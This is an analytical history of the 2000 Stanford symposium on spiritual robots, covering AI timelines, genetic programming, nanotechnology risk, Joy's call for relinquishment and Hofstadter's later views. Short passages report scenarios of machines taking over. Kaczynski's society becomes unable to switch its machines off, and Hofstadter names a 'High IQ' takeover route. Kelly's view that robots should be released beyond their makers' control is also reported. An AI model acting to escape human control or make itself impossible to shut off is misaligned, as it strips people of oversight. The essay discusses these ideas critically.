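Moravec spoke after Joy and spent much of his time responding to Joy's talk, then hurried through his own slides. He said Kurzweil had already covered nearly everything he had planned to say, though he preferred a different route. He called robotics the underdog among the technologies under discussion.

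Mobile robots had sold poorly. By the 1960s some factories had vehicles that followed signals from buried wires, steered by a circuit with a couple of vacuum tubes. In the 1980s manufacturers added microprocessors, and the vehicles could navigate by markers on the walls or by a program written for one particular route. Few customers bought them, because each installation needed a specialist. Moravec showed a security robot that patrolled warehouses, but only a couple of hundred were in use. A cleaning robot was even less economical, because a specialist had to map every room and it was cheaper to pay somebody the minimum wage to push an ordinary machine.

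Moravec thought that 1,000 MIPS would change this. The Stanford Cart had mapped about thirty objects, whereas the new computers could use camera images to build a three-dimensional map of hundreds of thousands of points and update it about once a second. Research robots with simpler, two-dimensional maps already ran up and down corridors for about a day before they got lost or stuck, but a customer would not put up with a robot that needed rescuing every day. Moravec estimated that three-dimensional maps would raise the interval to months, which he thought was probably good enough for a first range of products. The business plan depended on this estimate.

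Someone in the audience seems to have asked how such a machine compared with an animal. Moravec said he had worked hard to find one of the right size and had settled on the guppy, a small aquarium fish. He had estimated the processing power of the human retina at 1,000 MIPS, so on his scale a guppy has about as much as one retina.

This gave sceptics something they could check without waiting for 2040. Robots with the computing power of a guppy could follow a corridor for a day, while a guppy finds food, courts mates and escapes from larger fish. Moravec could reply that the computers were new and the programs for them newer still. But he had written that if robots with the power of a brain still lacked some animal skill, brains must have something that computers lack. By his own scale, robots could already be given a small version of that test, and they were not yet passing it.

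He then described his four generations of robots and explained more of how the later ones would work. A third-generation robot would rehearse its actions in a simulation and correct the simulation whenever the real result differed, so its model of the household would keep improving. The model would also record what things are for and what people like, for instance that the robot's owner likes to watch *The X-Files*. The robot could hold a simple conversation about its plans for the day, but it would understand only concrete things and places, and nothing outside the house. A fourth-generation robot would test its abstract plans in the simulation, so it could detect faulty reasoning when a plan failed there.

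The corrections address a common worry that reasoning programs manipulate symbols with no connection to the world. In Moravec's design, the symbols refer to objects in a model that the robot constantly checks against its camera images. But the design is only a sketch, and he did not explain how a robot would infer its owner's feelings from the owner's behavior.

His early dates were already slipping. In print he had expected three-dimensional maps on factory vehicles by about 2000 and robot vacuum cleaners by 2005. At Stanford he said the maps would appear on vehicles within five years and the vacuum cleaner before 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners did go on sale in that decade, though the popular early ones cleaned without a map. He still thought the universal robot might arrive as soon as 2010, but he wanted a series of machines with arms that could fetch things and scrub toilets to come between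 it and the vacuum cleaner. His new dates left hardly any time to develop and sell those machines, and later that year he postponed the universal robot.

### Holland on software

Holland accepted that machines would eventually become intelligent, but he rejected the time frame. According to the Slashdot summary, he did not expect intelligent machines even by 2100. His doubts deserve particular attention because he was a pioneer of one of the methods Kurzweil and Moravec were counting on.

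Holland's main point was that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". Kaplan also understood him to say that the effectiveness of software was not doubling every 18 months, or anywhere near that fast. Kurzweil had claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked him about this, he mentioned only better development tools. Such tools help programmers write more code, but the audience knew that writing more code can achieve little, which is why Joy's joke about operating systems was popular.

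Neither Holland nor Kurzweil offered a measure of software progress, which is harder to quantify than transistor counts because a program's quality depends on what people want it to do. Holland's claim that software had not kept pace was therefore as hard to prove as Kurzweil's claim that it had. The burden of proof was on Kurzweil, however, because his dates depended on the software being ready in time.

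Holland illustrated the point with Go, an Asian board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The Slashdot attendee understood him to say that Go has about 10^30 times as many positions as chess. This figure is far too small. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives:

3^361 ≈ 10^172 arrangements

The rules exclude roughly 99% of these and leave about 10^170. For chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated about 10^43 positions in 1950, and later estimates are not much higher. Letting each of the 64 squares be empty or hold any of the twelve kinds of piece greatly overcounts the positions, yet gives only 13^64, or about 10^71. The true ratio is therefore around 10^125. The error weakened Holland's example, whether he misspoke or the attendee misheard him.

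He also said that adding rows and columns to a Go board wipes out the gains from faster computers, which is true for a program that has to examine every position. A 20-by-20 board has 39 more points than the standard 19-by-19 board, and so about 3^39, or 4 × 10^18, times as many arrangements. A computer needs 62 doublings in speed to make up for that, which would take 93 years at the Moore's law rate of one every 18 months.

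But no successful program plays by examining every position, even in chess. At Deep Blue's rate of 200 million positions a second, going through Shannon's 10^43 positions would take about 10^27 years. Deep Blue instead looked some moves ahead and scored the result. That method is harder to apply in Go because programmers did not know how to write a good scoring rule, and looking ahead takes more computation when there are more possible moves. One extra row also does not make the game 10^18 times harder for a human player. The example shows that raw speed would not be enough to master Go, as Holland said, but it does not show that Go was beyond computers. In 2016 a program that had learned to judge positions beat one of the world's best players.

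Kaplan noted another of Holland's comparisons, that the problems facing a lizard are much more complicated than chess or Go. This poses a difficulty for Moravec, who had rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS and the lizard-like robot of his first generation at 5,000. If Holland was right, the harder problem needs a six-hundredth of the computing power. Moravec could accept this, because he thought evolution had given animals superbly efficient programs for seeing and moving. But engineers would then have to find software as good as the lizard's. They could use his scale to estimate how fast a computer they needed, but not how long it would take to find the software.

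Holland explained the limits of genetic algorithms, one method of search. The user has to supply a fitness function, which scores candidates so that the better ones can breed, and an environment in which to test them. For many problems, nobody knows what either should be. Holland's example was evolving an ecosystem. A program can score a bridge design by its weight and strength, but there is no obvious score for an ecosystem, or for a mind that is one per cent of the way to being intelligent.

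The Slashdot attendee was most impressed by Holland's conclusion that predictions thirty years ahead have always proved wrong unless they had a strong theory behind them. Holland thought scientists understood very little about intelligence, and he compared the field with fusion power, where five decades of work and billions of dollars had not made up for the lack of a good enough theory.

"Always" is too strong for a claim that no list of predictions supports, and Holland's rule also applies to his own forecast. If nobody has a theory of intelligence, nobody can say that a century is too short. The rule supports a wide range of dates, including some as early as Kurzweil's, but it counts against dates as precise as 2029. It also counts against treating the law of accelerating returns as a theory of intelligence, since the curve describes the price of computing.

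### Koza's brain-second

Koza's reason for doubt was almost the opposite of Holland's. He thought evolution could produce the software but would need an enormous amount of computing to do it.

In genetic programming, a computer starts with a population of random programs and scores each by how well it does a given task. It then makes a new generation by copying the better programs, swapping parts between them and introducing occasional random changes, and repeats the cycle until some program does the task well. The programs may be instructions for building something. To evolve an electrical filter, Koza's group simulated the circuit that each program built and scored it by how closely its output matched the specification. In 1996 the group evolved a filter design that George Campbell had patented in 1917.

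To say how much computing such results cost, Koza compared it with the work of a brain. Kaplan's notes give the calculation. The brain has about 10^12 connections, and each can process information in about a millisecond, so it does about a thousand operations a second:

10^12 connections × 10^3 operations per second = 10^15 operations per second

Koza called 10^15 operations a brain-second, the amount of computation a brain does in one second. The 1,000-MIPS computers that Moravec was pleased with each do 10^9 operations a second, so one of them needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to do the same amount.

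The figure lies between the other two estimates on the panel, ten times Moravec's and a twentieth of the 2 × 10^16 that Kurzweil gave in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The number of connections used to calculate it looks low. Neuroscientists usually count around 10^11 neurons with a thousand or more connections each, or at least 10^14 connections in total. With 10^14 connections, one second of brain activity amounts to 10^17 operations, which would take the same computer more than three years. There is no standard method for such estimates. When Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, later studied how much computing would match a brain, its investigator consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods.

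Koza reported that his experiments began to match human performance when he could use one to three brain-seconds of computation on a problem, which is 12 to 35 days on a 1,000-MIPS machine. He took this as a sign of how much further there was to go, because if a small piece of design work requires a whole brain-second, evolving something like a human mind must require vastly more computation.

As a rough example, suppose a researcher evolves minds in a population of 1,000 over 100 generations, and needs an hour of behaviour to score each candidate. That makes 100,000 candidates at 3,600 brain-seconds each, or 360 million brain-seconds. A computer as powerful as a whole brain would need more than eleven years to run them, and 100 generations may be far too few. A 1,000-MIPS machine of 2000 is twenty doublings short of Koza's figure for the brain, so at 18 months per doubling, a machine of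 the same price would reach that figure in about 2030. On Koza's view, the search for a mind would become practical only some time after that.

Yet the brain-second is an odd unit for measuring difficulty. Campbell surely spent more than three seconds on his filter. If his brain did 10^15 operations a second for even one working week, he used over 100,000 brain-seconds, and Koza's computer found the design using a tiny fraction of that computation. But most of what a brain does is unrelated to the problem its owner is thinking about, and Koza's team had also made the search easier by choosing the components and the scoring rule. The figure of one to three brain-seconds is therefore an estimate of how much computing this method needed before it gave useful results, and we cannot infer from it what share of a mind the program had reproduced.

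Koza later had more evidence that computing power limited his method. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) listed 76 results from many groups that met at least one of eight tests, such as matching an earlier patented invention or being publishable as new science. The number and intricacy of the results had risen broadly in line with the available computing power, which supports Moravec's view that faster machines bring better programs. But the number of researchers in the field had grown too, and Koza, who invented the method, could count only the successes he knew about. Many of the successes were in work such as circuit design, where a simulator can score candidates automatically, so they do not address Holland's objection about tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule.

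Kurzweil had a quick reply to the brain-second. His speech recognition software took a long time to train, but once trained, it could be copied as often as he liked. Likewise, evolution would have to search for a mind only once, and each copy afterwards would take almost no effort. On the mailing list, Robert Bradbury (2000), in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, made a similar point about people, whose brains contain only a few dollars' worth of materials but take many years to train.

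This is a good argument about how fast intelligent machines would spread after the first one, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the first would appear, because someone still has to pay for the original search. Bradbury was replying to another subscriber, Billy Brown, who addressed that cost more directly. Brown wrote that a machine able to do 10^15 operations a second was already under construction for perhaps $100 million, and that researchers would get the same power for $1 million within a decade or so. His estimate was reasonable, since a hundredfold fall in price takes ten years at 18 months per doubling. But such a machine gives researchers one brain-second of computation per second, and Koza's worry was how many brain-seconds they would need.

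An audience member asked whether the computers of 2000 could run an intelligent program slowly, if people knew how to write one. Kurzweil and Moravec answered that current machines had neither the storage nor the power. A lack of power would only slow the program down, though a lack of storage could prevent it from running at all. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, a 1,000-MIPS machine would need 28 hours to produce one second of thought, and by Koza's it would need 11.6 days. Brown thought such a slow intelligence would be useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then a young writer on artificial intelligence, disagreed, arguing that a working program would prove its makers had solved the problem of intelligence and would run faster on next year's hardware.

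Yudkowsky was right about what a slow program would prove, but nobody had one, which is evidence for Holland's position. In 2000 the program was still missing, and faster hardware alone would not produce it. Still, researchers find good programs partly by running bad ones and seeing what goes wrong, and nobody can do that when each second of thought takes 11.6 days to run. Moravec had made a similar point to Hanson when he stressed the importance of trial and error. Slow hardware can therefore delay the discovery of software, even if the finished software would run on an old machine. This somewhat weakens Holland's distinction between hardware and software, but it doesn't support the forecast dates, because the number of trials needed is still unknown.

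### Drake's telescopes and Kelly's many minds

Drake's talk had little to do with the dates. He explained that for years radio telescopes had cost about as much per pound as hamburger, while electronics kept getting cheaper. Astronomers were therefore replacing giant dishes with arrays of small ones, linked electronically into a single instrument. In the Ceptual Institute attendee's account, monitoring the whole sky was only a factor of a thousand away. Drake did not draw a lesson for artificial intelligence, but his example resembles Holland's. The steel in a dish does not follow Moore's law either, and the astronomers progressed by finding a design that needed less of it.

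Kelly, who introduced himself as a social observer rather than a scientist, was the only speaker who set out to answer the question in the symposium's title. In *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) took the question's six main words in reverse order, from "2100" to "will". He said that, at 25 years per generation, civilisation had lasted about 400 generations and 2100 was only four away.

Kelly answered "no way" to the question of whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. His main argument was that new species rarely replace old ones. They usually live alongside them, which is why the earth now has millions of species, and most extinctions have other causes, such as comets. Kelly thought the same was true of technologies. He took a calculator from his pocket and pointed out that it was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, and that nobody felt threatened by it. He expected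 people to create another one or two million kinds of mind, each as unlike a human being as the calculator.

Kelly's answer is compatible with most of what Kurzweil and Moravec forecast. He agreed that machines would come to do each thing people do, but he expected a great many specialists rather than one general successor. This view makes some economic sense. In a later written version, in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that nobody needs to build a copy of human intelligence, since people already make the original so easily. Kling had made much the same point at Indiana about what companies would pay for. Kelly was also more cautious about the machines in the written version, denying that robots would be able, or even want, to do everything that humans do.

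The biological comparison is less reassuring than Kelly suggested. Several human species shared the earth 100,000 years ago, and only ours remains, although researchers still argue about why the others disappeared. New species mostly coexist with old ones when they use different resources. Moravec's universal robot was meant to do any simple job a person could do, and would compete with people for work. The calculator is harmless because it can do only one thing, but whether the machines of 2100 would be as limited was the point in dispute. Kelly also gave no reason why a million specialized machines could not together do all the work people do for a living.

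That prospect did not trouble him, because people would then be free to do anything they wanted. He also thought that a technology is powerful in proportion to how far it escapes its makers' control. He thought people should train robots to be good citizens and then let them go, as parents do with teenagers. Joy had already told the same audience that he most feared machines beyond anyone's control.

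## The dispute over danger at Stanford

Bill Joy accepted Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts and concluded that people should stop working towards some of what the two men described. He told the Stanford audience that he was worried because he expected computers and nanomachines to keep improving. Many of his listeners probably knew the argument already. His essay for the April issue of *Wired* was public by 17 March, when The Register (2000) discussed it, and the attendee who wrote the Slashdot summary thought the essay had helped to fill the hall.

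### Joy's essay

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He recalled Kurzweil saying that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answering that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before it came out.

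The passage in the book that troubled Joy most described people letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until society depended on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Readers learned only on the next page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He found support for it in Moravec's *Robot*, which compared robots in a completely free market to the North American mammals that had wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials. Moravec had added that governments could tax the robot industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

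Joy designed microprocessors, so his opinion of the hardware forecasts carries some weight. Until 1999 he expected Moore's law to end around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits made from individual molecules had become practical, and he decided that progress could continue for another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which amounts to one doubling every 18 months. If a machine in 2000 ran at 1,000 MIPS, its 2030 counterpart would run at 10^9 MIPS, ten times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and a tenth of Kurzweil's.

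The same news changed Joy's mind about molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build machines atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. Other physicists had persuaded him years earlier that it might never work, but he now thought the crucial breakthrough quite likely within twenty years. A self-copying machine would require far more than a molecular circuit, however, and Joy gave little reason to think that such circuits would soon lead to one.

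Joy based his main argument on a comparison with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large facilities. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might require little besides knowledge, which anyone can copy, so a small group or even one person could do what had previously taken a state. The products of these technologies could also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can keep multiplying after its maker has lost control of it. Joy told the interviewer Casey Walker that the harm could then far exceed the scale of the original act, whether malicious or accidental.

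In Kaplan's notes at Ceptual Institute, Hofstadter distinguishes a "High IQ" route to destroying the planet, in which intelligent machines take over, from a "Low IQ" route, in which nanomachines copy themselves without limit and turn everything into "gray goo". The second route doesn't require an artificial mind, so Holland's and Koza's doubts about the forecast dates apply only to Joy's fear of robots. Someone who expected no intelligent machine before 2100 could still share his fear of an engineered plague.

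Holland thought the poor state of software would delay intelligent machines. Joy, who had spent his career trying to make software reliable, expected people to build the machines anyway and get them wrong.

### What relinquishment would involve

Joy wanted people to hold back the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment, even if that meant leaving some kinds of knowledge unpursued. He had considered defences, including nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of artificial immune system that would protect the living world from runaway replicators. But Joy thought such a shield could malfunction and attack the living world, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body.

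Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because they were hard to develop but would then be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy wanted similar verification for the new technologies, on a much larger scale, along with an ethical oath for scientists and a willingness to blow the whistle on colleagues. He admitted that companies would resist inspection and that forbidden work would be hard to tell from legitimate work when both used the same methods.

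The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. The American decision does show that a government can renounce a weapon without waiting for its rivals. But the United States was giving up a weapon of doubtful military value, while Joy was asking companies to give up research that might also cure diseases and earn a great deal of money.

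Joy was less specific at Stanford. The Slashdot summary describes an eloquent plea for restraint and for avoiding "the democratization of evil", but its author could not tell what form the restraint should take. Another attendee remembered Joy citing arms-control treaties and, once, strict liability for companies that developed dangerous technologies. Liability is a poor deterrent here because no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, a problem Joy had raised in a note to his essay.

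The same attendee believed, from memory, that Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. Joy's essay suggests where the numbers came from. It cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which implies a risk below 50 per cent. The two figures do not make a range, because Leslie gave only a minimum and Kurzweil only a maximum. Joy offered no calculation of his own.

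### Merkle on attack and defence

Ralph Merkle answered Joy most directly. He asked whether nanotechnology would favour attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. Since nobody knew, he thought the sensible course was more research. Kaplan's notes list three more reasons for rejecting relinquishment: people who do no research don't understand what they are talking about, "bad guys" will get the technology anyway, and technology can save lives.

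Joy then asked Merkle whether biological weapons favoured the attacker or the defender, and he replied, "I'm not sure." The Slashdot summary described this as embarrassing. Some commenters defended Merkle, and one pointed out that no immune system is perfect and no microbe always wins. The answer was honest, but it weakened his case, because biologists had studied germs for more than a century. If that work had not told him which side they favoured, a few more years of nanotechnology research might not settle the matter either. Some of that research would also create the knowledge that Joy feared. Merkle could reply that theoretical work and computer simulation, which he did himself, carry less risk than building the machines.

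His argument about "bad guys" is stronger. In an interview that June, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all", because only the least responsible people would carry on. A rough example shows what this assumes. Suppose that 1,000 groups are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has one chance in a thousand of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

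1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

If relinquishment stops 99 per cent of the groups, ten are left and the risk falls to about 1 per cent a year. An imperfect ban would be very effective, at least at buying time. For Merkle to be right, each remaining group would have to be about a hundred times as dangerous as the average group had been. That could happen, since people who ignore such a ban are not a random sample and responsible researchers would no longer be working on defences. But it depends on who the groups are, so "not effective at all" is too strong as a general rule.

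### Replicators without a blueprint

Merkle also proposed a technical safeguard called the broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle later explained in detail in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). In this design, the tiny machines that do the building hold no plans, unlike living cells and early designs for self-copying machines, which carry complete plans for making copies. A central computer, large enough for people to see and control, sends each instruction to all the machines at once, for instance as pulses of pressure. They carry out each instruction as it arrives, so if the broadcast stops, they can't build anything, including copies of themselves.

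Broadcasting instructions to the builders makes them smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch them to a new product by changing the broadcast. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because no builder can work on its own.

Broadcasting instructions to replicators, rather than storing them on the machines, is a good safeguard against the gray goo accident Joy described, in which replicators escape from a laboratory and keep multiplying, but a poor one against deliberate misuse, which Merkle himself listed as a separate danger. A commenter on Slashdot objected that some people would put the instructions on the machines anyway. Someone could also take over the broadcast. Freitas and Merkle compare the machines to ribosomes, which make proteins by following messages copied from a cell's DNA. But viruses reproduce by getting ribosomes to follow viral messages, so the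 comparison also illustrates the risk of a takeover.

### Moravec's immune system

In the organism.earth transcript, Moravec says the chance of stopping these technologies is "essentially zero". He agrees with Joy that they need no special materials and that people can develop them on a small scale, and adds that competition would force companies to adopt every small improvement. The easier a technology is to develop, the more people can misuse it and the harder it is to ban, so Joy and Moravec drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. Joy's essay is convincing about the danger, but it also contains much of the argument against his remedy.

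Competition explains why companies would keep making better robots and medicines, but it is a less convincing reason to think that every ban must fail, because few companies would profit from making a germ more deadly. A narrow ban on purely destructive work would face much less commercial pressure than the broad relinquishment Joy seemed to want, though it would also leave more of the dangerous knowledge in circulation.

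Moravec expected defences to evolve, as immune systems had after organisms began to eat one another. He compared the new technologies to dynamite. Books had spread instructions for making it and some people had misused it, but society had learned to cope. He said an engineered disease might cause considerable damage if released, but the world would mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it.

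The dynamite comparison overlooks Joy's main point, because an explosion doesn't keep spreading, even if the recipe for dynamite does. Outnumbering attackers a thousand to one also helps less against something that multiplies. Anything that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold in ten days, and the defenders first have to work out what they are fighting. Better medicine does support Moravec, who said that doctors could now deal with diseases in ways unknown in the time of the great plagues. But immune systems evolved because the organisms without them died, so the history of life gives more reason to expect life in general to survive than any one species.

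Moravec also suggested that people could escape biological threats by ceasing to be biological. This did not reassure Joy, who thought humanity might be lost in the process.

### Kurzweil's joke and Holland's regulators

During the discussion, Kurzweil read out a fake news story announcing that Sun Microsystems was giving up all work that would make its software smarter. The audience laughed, but the joke was also an argument. Sun was Joy's own company and was producing the tools that others would use, and Joy hadn't said where he would draw the line. He had seen this difficulty, and wrote in his essay that he could imagine one day feeling morally obliged to stop his work.

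Within half an hour Kurzweil was more conciliatory. The attendee whose report appears at Ceptual Institute understood him to say that pursuing every line of research at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise, and thought he was sincere. Kurzweil (2000) took a similar position in *Promise and Peril*, a rebuttal of Joy published that October. He held that the technologies were inevitable but called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

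In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil took some comfort from society's relative success against software viruses, which also copy themselves. He used it as evidence that defences could keep up. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, had already addressed this comparison in his essay. A software virus at worst disables machines or brings down a network, and engineers can repair the damage and prepare for the next one, but they cannot bring back people who die in an epidemic.

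Holland took a middle position. According to Kaplan's notes, he said that the Manhattan Project had posed the same kinds of danger, and that the answer was to set up bodies to regulate the work and encourage discussion of the risks. He thought the main thing was to avoid unrecoverable mistakes.

This rule would allow trial and error in most research and reserve strict control for things that could not be recalled once released. It fits Joy's distinction between a bomb and a replicator. But regulators would need to recognise an unrecoverable mistake before anyone made it, and the Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent. Its physicists calculated whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere and found the risk tiny, but after the war a plan for international control of atomic energy failed at the United Nations, and an arms race followed. A regulator that could forbid some experiments would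 also be enforcing a limited form of relinquishment, so Holland was closer to Joy than Merkle or Moravec was.

### The shows of hands

Joy asked the audience to vote on whether nanotechnology favoured offence or defence. According to one attendee's comment on Slashdot, about half raised their hands for offence and about a third for defence. Merkle then asked who thought the question needed more study, and over two thirds raised their hands.

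The commenter took this as a point for Merkle, but the three results are compatible. If nobody voted for both offence and defence, five sixths of the audience took a side, and at least half must have both taken a side and asked for more study. Many of them presumably had a guess and wanted to know whether it was right. Merkle's question was also easy to agree with, because it didn't mention any cost or danger of the research. Nobody seems to have asked for a vote on relinquishment itself.

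The figures are one attendee's estimate of raised hands in a crowded hall, and the audience had chosen to spend a Saturday afternoon on the subject. Few of them were experts, and another attendee remembered that hardly anyone raised a hand when Merkle asked who had heard of the broadcast architecture. The votes suggest that Joy's fear was common in the room, but they can't show what scientists thought or whether nanotechnology favours the attacker.

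The audience's mood is also hard to judge. The Ceptual Institute attendee thought the audience mostly preferred Merkle's promise of abundance, but a crowd surrounded Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

Two weeks after the symposium, Brown and Duguid (2000) published *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They thought Joy saw technology rushing forward but overlooked the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that might slow it down.

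Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected a small reactor in every home. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of the reply, adds that as late as 1974 experts were forecasting some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. Accidents, regulators, worried neighbours and competing fuels kept the actual number to about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and farmers turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize was found where it wasn't supposed to be.

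These examples are good evidence against Moravec's claim that nobody can stop a useful technology, but weaker evidence against Joy. Reactors and seeds come from companies that need customers, permits and insurance, which gives society many ways to restrain them. Joy was most afraid of individuals and small groups who would need none of these things, and who therefore couldn't be stopped by a boycott.

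Brown and Duguid also thought futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as easy. This is a fair criticism of Joy's leap from molecular circuits to runaway replicators. Brown and Duguid knew the field first-hand from working with Merkle and Drexler at Xerox on simulations of molecular machines. They accepted that such devices were possible in theory, but said nobody had worked out in any detail how to get from a simulation to a practical system, and that useful devices were probably decades away.

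In the longer version, they suggested that any new self-replicating thing would depend on its material surroundings, which would limit its spread. That must be true, since nothing can multiply without raw materials and energy, but Joy worried about how much damage it would do before reaching that limit. An epidemic also stops spreading eventually, often because it has already infected most of the people it could.

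Brown and Duguid ended the first reply by comparing Joy to Thomas Malthus, who had predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society. They thought such warnings had helped prevent the predicted disasters, and they thanked Joy for his. They offered no evidence that Malthus's warning did more to prevent famine than better farming did. But if they were right about the value of warnings, people had a good reason to take Joy's seriously.

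## Hofstadter's changing judgement, 1993–2025

Hofstadter moderated the Stanford symposium, so the notes from that afternoon record more of his guests' opinions than his own. But he had started writing about machine successors several years before the two books appeared, and he was still answering questions about them in 2025. He judged separately whether machines could match the human mind at all, when they might do it, and whether that would be a good thing. He gave all three judgements in interviews in 2007, 2023 and 2025.

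| | 2007 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could machines match us? | Probably, eventually | Yes, and they may soon surpass us | Very possible |
| When? | Centuries at least, though he didn't know | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 | No time frame, but he had 2033 in mind for a title |
| Would it be good? | No, he wouldn't want to be alive then | No, he found it terrifying | No, he was very frightened |

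The second answer changed by far the most.

### Who will be we?

Hofstadter told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he wrote an essay in about 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?" He took the idea of machines as our "mindchildren" from Moravec. People readily think of their great-great-grandchildren as "us", although they will never meet them, and Hofstadter wondered whether intelligent machines would have the same claim to be called "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093.

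The question presupposes that machine successors are possible, and its original date put them five centuries away. The new date was close to the one in the Stanford symposium's title. It was probably not Hofstadter's own forecast, since he was still talking about centuries in 2007.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that artificial intelligence would take a long time to develop. He guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might be bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong by beating Kasparov in May 1997.

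That autumn, he organised four public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity. According to Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, he had long criticised major artificial intelligence projects, but had found a few areas where programs gave "amazingly human-like results". He wanted to know whether these programs reproduced human thought in any deep way or used tricks that happened to produce similar results.

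These events paired the builders of programs with critics, unlike the panel of 2000. Monroe Newborn, who had developed an early chess program and believed that Deep Blue was thinking, appeared with Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and former captain of the American Olympic chess team who had written critically about computer chess. Ashwin Ram, who claimed that his program ISAAC could understand science fiction, faced a cognitive scientist and a professor of English. The session on humour brought together the comedian Steve Martin and Kim Binsted, whose program Jape made up puns.

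Whether a program relied on tricks would hardly have mattered to Searle, because he denied that running any program could produce understanding. Hofstadter thought that the right kind of program would understand, so he had to look at how each one worked.

### Cope's mazurkas

The largest of the four symposia, on musical composition, lasted two days. Much of it concerned Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. EMI imitated the style of dead composers by recombining their music:

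1. Cope gave it a set of similar pieces by one composer, such as Chopin's mazurkas.
2. The program cut them into short fragments and recorded how each fragment led into the next.
3. It searched for "signatures", short patterns that recur in several of the composer's pieces, and kept them whole.
4. It built a new piece from the fragments, joining those that followed one another smoothly and arranging them so that musical tension rose and fell roughly as in the originals.

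The program can follow this procedure without hearing music or ever having felt anything. Yet Hofstadter had written in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world and know joy and grief. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that he would have staked his life on this.

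Mitchell described how Hofstadter played one of EMI's mazurkas on his piano. It didn't sound exactly like Chopin, but it was close enough to trouble him deeply. He later gave a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, where the audience heard a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. Many listeners, including teachers of composition and music theory, took the program's piece for the real Chopin.

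In his essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", Hofstadter considered three unwelcome explanations: Chopin, music, or the human mind might be shallower than he had thought.

A fourth explanation is that much of the depth came from Chopin. The fragments and the patterns that held them together were his, and Cope chose which results to present. The Eastman test therefore shows that experts can mistake a skilful recombination for an original, but not that a program could have invented Chopin's style. It still counts heavily against Hofstadter's 1979 view that producing convincing new pieces, even in an old style, would require having lived a life, since EMI produced them without that experience.

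The 1997 symposium also included melody simulations by Steve Larson, a professor and jazz improviser at the University of Oregon. Hofstadter thought that Larson's simulations were more psychologically realistic than EMI, but that EMI's compositions were more lifelike. This counted against the view, which Hofstadter held, that progress would depend on understanding the mind.

### A case for examining the forecasts

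Hofstadter's long essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" explains why he paid attention to Kurzweil and Moravec. It appeared in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005), the volume in Holland's honour to which Koza also contributed. Hofstadter grouped their books with two others, Kelly's *Out of Control* and Damien Broderick's *The Spike*. He made clear how sensational he found the central claim, that humanity was about to produce its own successors and make itself obsolete.

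As in the symposium's announcement, Hofstadter took the books seriously because of their authors' credentials and their often favourable reviews in serious publications. *Scientific American* had made Moravec's book an editors' choice. President Clinton had given Kurzweil the National Medal of Technology for inventions that helped disabled people, at almost the same time as Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*.

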